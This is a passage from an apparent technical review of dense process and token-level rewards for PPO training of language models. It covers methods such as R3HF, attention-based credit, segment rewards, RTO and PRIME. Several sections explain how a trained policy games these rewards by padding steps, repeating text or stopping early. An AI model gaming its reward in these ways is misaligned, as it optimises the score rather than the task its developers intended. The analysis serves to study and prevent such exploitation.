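1. A language model writes solutions to problems with known answers, and the software splits each solution into steps.
2. From the end of each step, a model writes several continuations.
3. The share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's label.
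4. A process reward model learns to predict these labels, and PPO uses its scores as rewards.

*Math-Shepherd*'s label is a Monte Carlo estimate of V, as He and colleagues observe. VinePPO makes the same estimate, but during training and with the current policy. *Math-Shepherd* samples the continuations once, before training, so its labels estimate V for the model that wrote them and go out of date as the policy improves. Labelling a 12-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 96 continuations.

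With eight continuations and an even chance of success, the label has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two neighbouring labels has a standard error of 0.25. But if the label is the share of continuations that succeed, its errors average to zero, and a network trained on many similar steps can average them out.

Another common rule calls a step good if at least one continuation succeeds, and its errors don't average out. Suppose a step contains a mistake from which the model recovers 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57, so the rule labels the step good about 57% of the time. At a recovery rate of 30%, this rises to 94%. More continuations make the problem worse, since each one gives the model another chance to recover.

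If PPO adds up the scores that a process reward model gives to each step, the policy can raise its reward by writing more steps, without solving more problems. For example, if every step scores 0.8, a solution in five steps earns 4.0, and the same solution in ten smaller steps earns 8.0. Rewarding the change in score from one step to the next removes this incentive.

### Attention weights

A cheaper approach is to take an existing reward model's score for the whole response and divide it among the tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does this with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each earlier token contributes to its computation at the current one. The method, attention-based credit (ABC), takes the attention weights from the last token to all the tokens of the response. He and colleagues give the reward of token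 t as

$$r_t = w_t\, R$$

where R is the reward model's score and $w_t$ is the weight on token t. ABC needs no extra training or labels. The weights add up to 1, so the total reward is still R.

The weights depend on the whole response, so an earlier token's reward may change with the tokens written after it. That reward is therefore not a baseline for the later tokens, and leaving it out of their returns can bias the gradient even when λ = 1 and the token rewards sum to the correct total.

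Suppose the second token of a two-token response can be A or B. With A, the response scores 1.0 and the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. With B, it scores 0.8 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The second token's return is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, so PPO would favour B, although A gives the higher-scoring response.

ABC also gives every token a reward with the same sign as the total, so a mistake in a response with a positive score gets a positive reward. Nikulkov's comparison on ProcessBench suggests that attention does not identify mistakes well. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 24.7 with ABC, compared with 43.2 for the best implicit process reward model of the same size.

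### Differences between prefix scores

Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *R3HF*, instead read the reward model's output at every token and reward each token with the change. If Φ(s) is the output for prefix s, and the output for the finished response is R, the reward for token t is

$$\tilde r_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The intermediate outputs cancel in the sum, leaving R − Φ(s₁). Φ(s₁) is the score of the prompt alone, so it is the same for every response to that prompt and can't change which response is best. Li and colleagues suggest that positive prompt scores encourage exploration and negative ones encourage caution, but a critic that has learned the new returns removes any such effect.

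This is the reward-shaping identity with the reward model's score as the potential, and it ties R3HF closely to ordinary PPO. Let V′ be the critic that trains on the new rewards. Its TD residual is

$$\tilde\delta_t = \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) + V'(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[\Phi(s_t) + V'(s_t)\big]$$

and at the last token the first bracket is R. These are exactly the residuals that ordinary PPO would compute with Φ + V′ as its critic. GAE uses nothing but residuals, so the advantages are also the same, at every λ. The critic's squared error is the same too, because subtracting Φ from the target has the same effect as adding it to the prediction. Apart from details such as clipping the critic's loss, R3HF is therefore ordinary PPO with a critic that has a frozen part, Φ, and a trained part, V′.

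At λ = 1, R3HF can change only the baseline, which becomes Φ + V′. The critic V′ has little left to learn if Φ is already close to V, but its task is harder if Φ is noisy, because it must cancel the noise. At a lower λ, the changes in Φ from token to token also affect the direction of the expected gradient, which may help or hurt training. Critics often start as copies of the reward model. If V′ does, Φ + V′ starts at about 2Φ, and training must first remove the extra Φ from V′.

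Nikulkov found that a standard reward model's output at the middle token was barely better than chance at picking the better response, which gives little reason to expect Φ to be a good critic. Li and colleagues nevertheless report large gains in one setting. They ran PPO at λ = 0.95 on Nectar, a set of chat questions, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise. The table shows average scores from the reward model.

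| Base model and task | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | R3HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, questions | −0.65 | 1.12 | 3.90 |
| LLaMA 7B, summaries | 1.08 | 1.88 | 2.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions | 2.61 | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries | 1.25 | 2.62 | 2.57 |

The gains are large with the older model and almost disappear with the newer one. A weak baseline may explain part of the difference. On the Nectar questions, GPT-4 judged that ordinary PPO beat the model it started from 37.5% of the time and lost 38.0% of the time, so the training had achieved almost nothing. R3HF won 59.5% of the time and lost 20.5%.

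R3HF's lead over ordinary PPO was much smaller when GPT-4 compared the two directly. On the questions, R3HF won 23.5% of comparisons, tied 59% and lost 17.5%. On the summaries, it won 47.5% and lost 42.5%. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons per task. If so, R3HF won 47 and lost 35 on the questions, a difference that chance could easily produce. The reward model for the questions was trained on only 5,000 examples, and R3HF may have raised its score from that model partly in ways that did not help it in GPT-4's comparisons.

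R3HF had its clearest win in direct comparisons on a task with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. It won 33.5% of comparisons and lost 16.5% when the reward was a simple combination of the two scores, but won only 18.5% and lost 17.5% when the software adjusted the balance between them during training.

Li and colleagues also tried dividing the final score equally among the tokens. This scored 1.07 on the Nectar questions, slightly below ordinary PPO, and 0.29 on the training prompts, compared with 0.81 for ordinary PPO. They suggest that the policy had difficulty identifying the important tokens. An equal split also has the same flaw as ABC, because each token's share depends on how the response ends. At λ = 1, the last token of a 100-token response would receive a return of only R/100, even if it decided the outcome.

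### Learned segments

Yin and colleagues argue that a token is too small a unit to reward, because it may be only a fragment of a word. Their reward model scores segments, which they divide using the starting model's uncertainty. The next token is usually easier to predict within a phrase than at the start of a new one, so they begin a new segment wherever the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, exceeds 1.75. Segments average at least ten tokens at this cutoff.

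The reward model scores each segment and averages the scores over the response. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the averages, so it needs only ordinary preferences between whole responses. As with token rewards, the loss does not determine how the score is divided among segments, so the method depends on the network learning, across many responses, that some phrases tend to appear in preferred answers.

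During PPO, the software normalises each segment's score according to its position in the response, then divides it equally among the segment's tokens. Yin and colleagues compared these segment rewards with a reward for the whole response and with a learned reward for every token. The first number in each cell is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the second is the win rate on Arena-Hard. Both tests use a language model as the judge.

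| Base model | Before PPO | Whole response | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 18.9% / 25.1% | 27.1% / 31.3% | 27.8% / 27.2% | 31.1% / 34.0% |
| Phi-3.1-mini, 3.8B | 14.9% / 14.5% | 19.4% / 19.5% | 22.5% / 23.2% | 26.2% / 28.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% / 10.4% | 21.2% / 18.7% | 23.8% / 26.0% | 25.1% / 30.4% |

Segment rewards come first in all six comparisons. Rewards for individual tokens beat the whole-response reward clearly on two of the three models.

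Yin and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one that He and colleagues' argument requires. They kept the segment reward model but gave its average score as a single reward at the end of the response. On Phi-3-mini, the AlpacaEval win rate was 27.2%, about the same as with an ordinary reward model and four percentage points below the dense version. This suggests that the dense version's gain did not come only from the segment model scoring whole responses more accurately.

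But the two versions have different objectives. The dense version maximises the sum of the segment scores, while the version with one reward maximises their average. If one response has four segments that each score 1 after normalisation and another has ten that each score 0.5, the first has the higher average but the lower sum. Giving the same sum as a single reward at the end would have isolated the effect of where the rewards are placed.

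Two of the other experiments kept the total reward the same. One assigned each segment's reward to a single token, and the other divided it equally among the segment's tokens. At λ = 1 this should make little difference, since the reward moves by only a few tokens. Yet the single-token version scored lower on AlpacaEval (26.0% against 31.1%) and higher on Arena-Hard (39.1% against 34.0%), and it produced longer answers. These differences could come from a lower λ, the critic's errors, or ordinary variation between training runs. If they come from ordinary variation, that variation is as large as the advantage of segment rewards over a single reward.

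The normalisation matters even more. Without it, segment rewards scored 19.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 27.1% for ordinary PPO. Using one mean and standard deviation for all segments gave 17.3%. If a dense reward has the wrong zero point, the policy gains or loses reward with every extra segment, so the reward influences the length of responses as well as their quality.

The worst result came from applying the ordinary reward model to segments. The AlpacaEval win rate fell to 14.4%, below the model's starting level, and the average answer shrank from 1,473 characters to 691. If the outputs at unfinished positions were mostly negative, as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* found, each additional segment would have lowered the policy's total reward, and stopping early would have been the easiest way to avoid that. R3HF uses the same kind of output without this effect because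 it rewards the differences between consecutive outputs, so the intermediate outputs cancel in the sum.

### Log-probability ratios

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The trained model also provides a score for every token. *DPO Meets PPO* uses these scores as PPO rewards in a method called reinforced token optimisation (RTO).

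The derivation starts from the goal of training on preferences, which is to maximise the expected score minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy for this goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes the reference model's probability of each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

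$$R(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so each term of the sum can serve as the reward for one token.

These terms also have a meaning of their own. Define a "soft" value for each prefix by averaging over the reference model's continuations:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

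The best policy multiplies the reference probability of a token by the factor by which that token raises the average of $e^{R/\beta}$. Hence

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = V^*(s \text{ followed by } a) - V^*(s)$$

The log-ratio is a difference between prefix scores, as in R3HF, but the scores come from V* instead of the reward model's raw output. In the algebra example, if the original policy is the reference model and β is 0.5, the log-ratio rewards are −0.06 for the plus sign and +0.18 for the minus sign, compared with true advantages of −0.08 and +0.32. Each reward has the same sign as the true advantage, but the sizes differ because V* gives extra weight to the best continuations.

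Because the probabilities at every prefix must add up to 1, exact scores for all responses would uniquely determine the log-ratios. But real preference data covers only a tiny fraction of responses, so a trained DPO model only approximates π*, and its token rewards may be wrong even where it ranks complete responses correctly.

Even exact log-ratios would differ from the current policy's advantages, because they reflect how π* would continue from each prefix. Using them as rewards with a critic and λ = 1 would correct for this, by the same cancellation as in R3HF, but using them directly as advantages would not.

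The ratios can also become very large for rare tokens. If the DPO model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.0001, the log-ratio is 4.6. For a token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it is only 0.12. If the ratios were exact, later tokens would offset an undeserved bonus, because R fixes the total. An approximate model doesn't guarantee this, so a policy could learn to collect rewards from tokens that have almost no probability under the reference model.

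The drift penalty limits this, but it can also remove the point of the exercise. If PPO uses the same β for the log-ratio reward and the penalty, the reference model cancels and the remaining reward for each token is

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The policy that maximises its expected total is the DPO model. A run can improve on that model only with different weights for the two terms or another source of reward. He and colleagues describe RTO as a way to add a DPO model's information to the reward, which would change the objective as well as the timing.

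Li and colleagues claim that DPO implicitly performs the kind of redistribution used in R3HF, but their proof has a gap. They cancel each token's normalising constant when they compare two responses, but the constant depends on the prefix, and the two responses have different prefixes. For example, suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives two next tokens equal probability. The logarithm of the constant is 0.43 if the tokens' rewards are +1 and −1, but 0 if both rewards are 0. The cancellation works when the prefix scores are V*, because the constants then all equal 1, but this is not guaranteed when the scores are an ordinary reward model's raw outputs.

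### Log-ratios learned from outcomes

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applies the same idea to responses with outcome labels. It defines a response's reward as the scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to it, and trains one of the models so that this reward predicts the label. The log-ratio is a sum of one term per token, and these terms serve as implicit process rewards.

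*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), known as PRIME, continues this training while the policy learns. The reward network and its frozen reference both start as copies of the initial policy, so every token's reward is zero at first. After each batch, a checker marks the responses right or wrong, and the reward network takes a step on the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\,l \log \sigma(r) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r)\big), \qquad r = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

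where l is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The derivative of this loss with respect to each token's log-probability is β(σ(r) − l), which is the same for every token in the response, so the network can't learn from one response which tokens mattered. Differences emerge over many responses, as tokens more common in successes gain probability and tokens more common in failures lose it. A critic has to learn from the same evidence, so PRIME's token rewards come from a different network and loss but add no new information about the steps.

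Updating the reward network lets it adapt as the policy changes, which a reward model trained once on fixed data cannot do. But the updates require new labels throughout training, which He and colleagues say limits the method in practice to tasks where labels are easy to obtain, such as mathematics. They acknowledge that ABC, RTO and PRIME improve on PPO, but object that none of these studies makes clear whether the improvement comes from token-level rewards or from additional information.

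### DeepSeek's objections and current practice

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its R1 reasoning model and decided against them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline.

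Later and concurrent work partly addresses the first two objections. Yin and colleagues find segments without defining steps, and log-ratios give every token a score. PRIME needs only outcome labels. But in Nikulkov's results on ProcessBench, reward models trained only on outcomes were still far behind those trained on step labels.

Whether a policy can exploit a reward model depends on the form of the reward as well as the model's accuracy. A policy can collect more positive scores by adding steps, or avoid negative ones by stopping early. Yin and colleagues show an answer about earthquakes that repeats the same sentence several times. Their token-level reward model gave high scores to some of the repeated tokens, while the segment model scored the repetitions consistently low. PRIME's updates to its reward network offer some protection because they use wrong answers that received high token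 rewards as negative examples, but the policy can still exploit the network's errors between updates.

A stricter safeguard is to reward only changes in a learned score and to replace the last score with the checker's verdict. The total reward then equals the verdict minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so extra text cannot raise it above the reward for a correct answer. However, by the algebra in R3HF, this is ordinary PPO with the learned score as part of the critic, so a better critic could provide any benefit that this dense reward does.

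Large training runs in 2026 have mostly followed that route. Qi and colleagues' mathematics runs and Wei and colleagues' terminal agents used a reward at the end and got their token-level signal from a critic. Nikulkov's PPO runs also took their reward only from the last token, even though the reward model had meaningful scores at earlier ones. Nikulkov lists reinforcement learning with dense token rewards as future work. Developers can still use information about intermediate steps without rewarding each token separately. To do this, He and colleagues recommend adding any step or format check to the final score, and they cite DeepSeek-R1 as a model whose training took the format of its reasoning into account.
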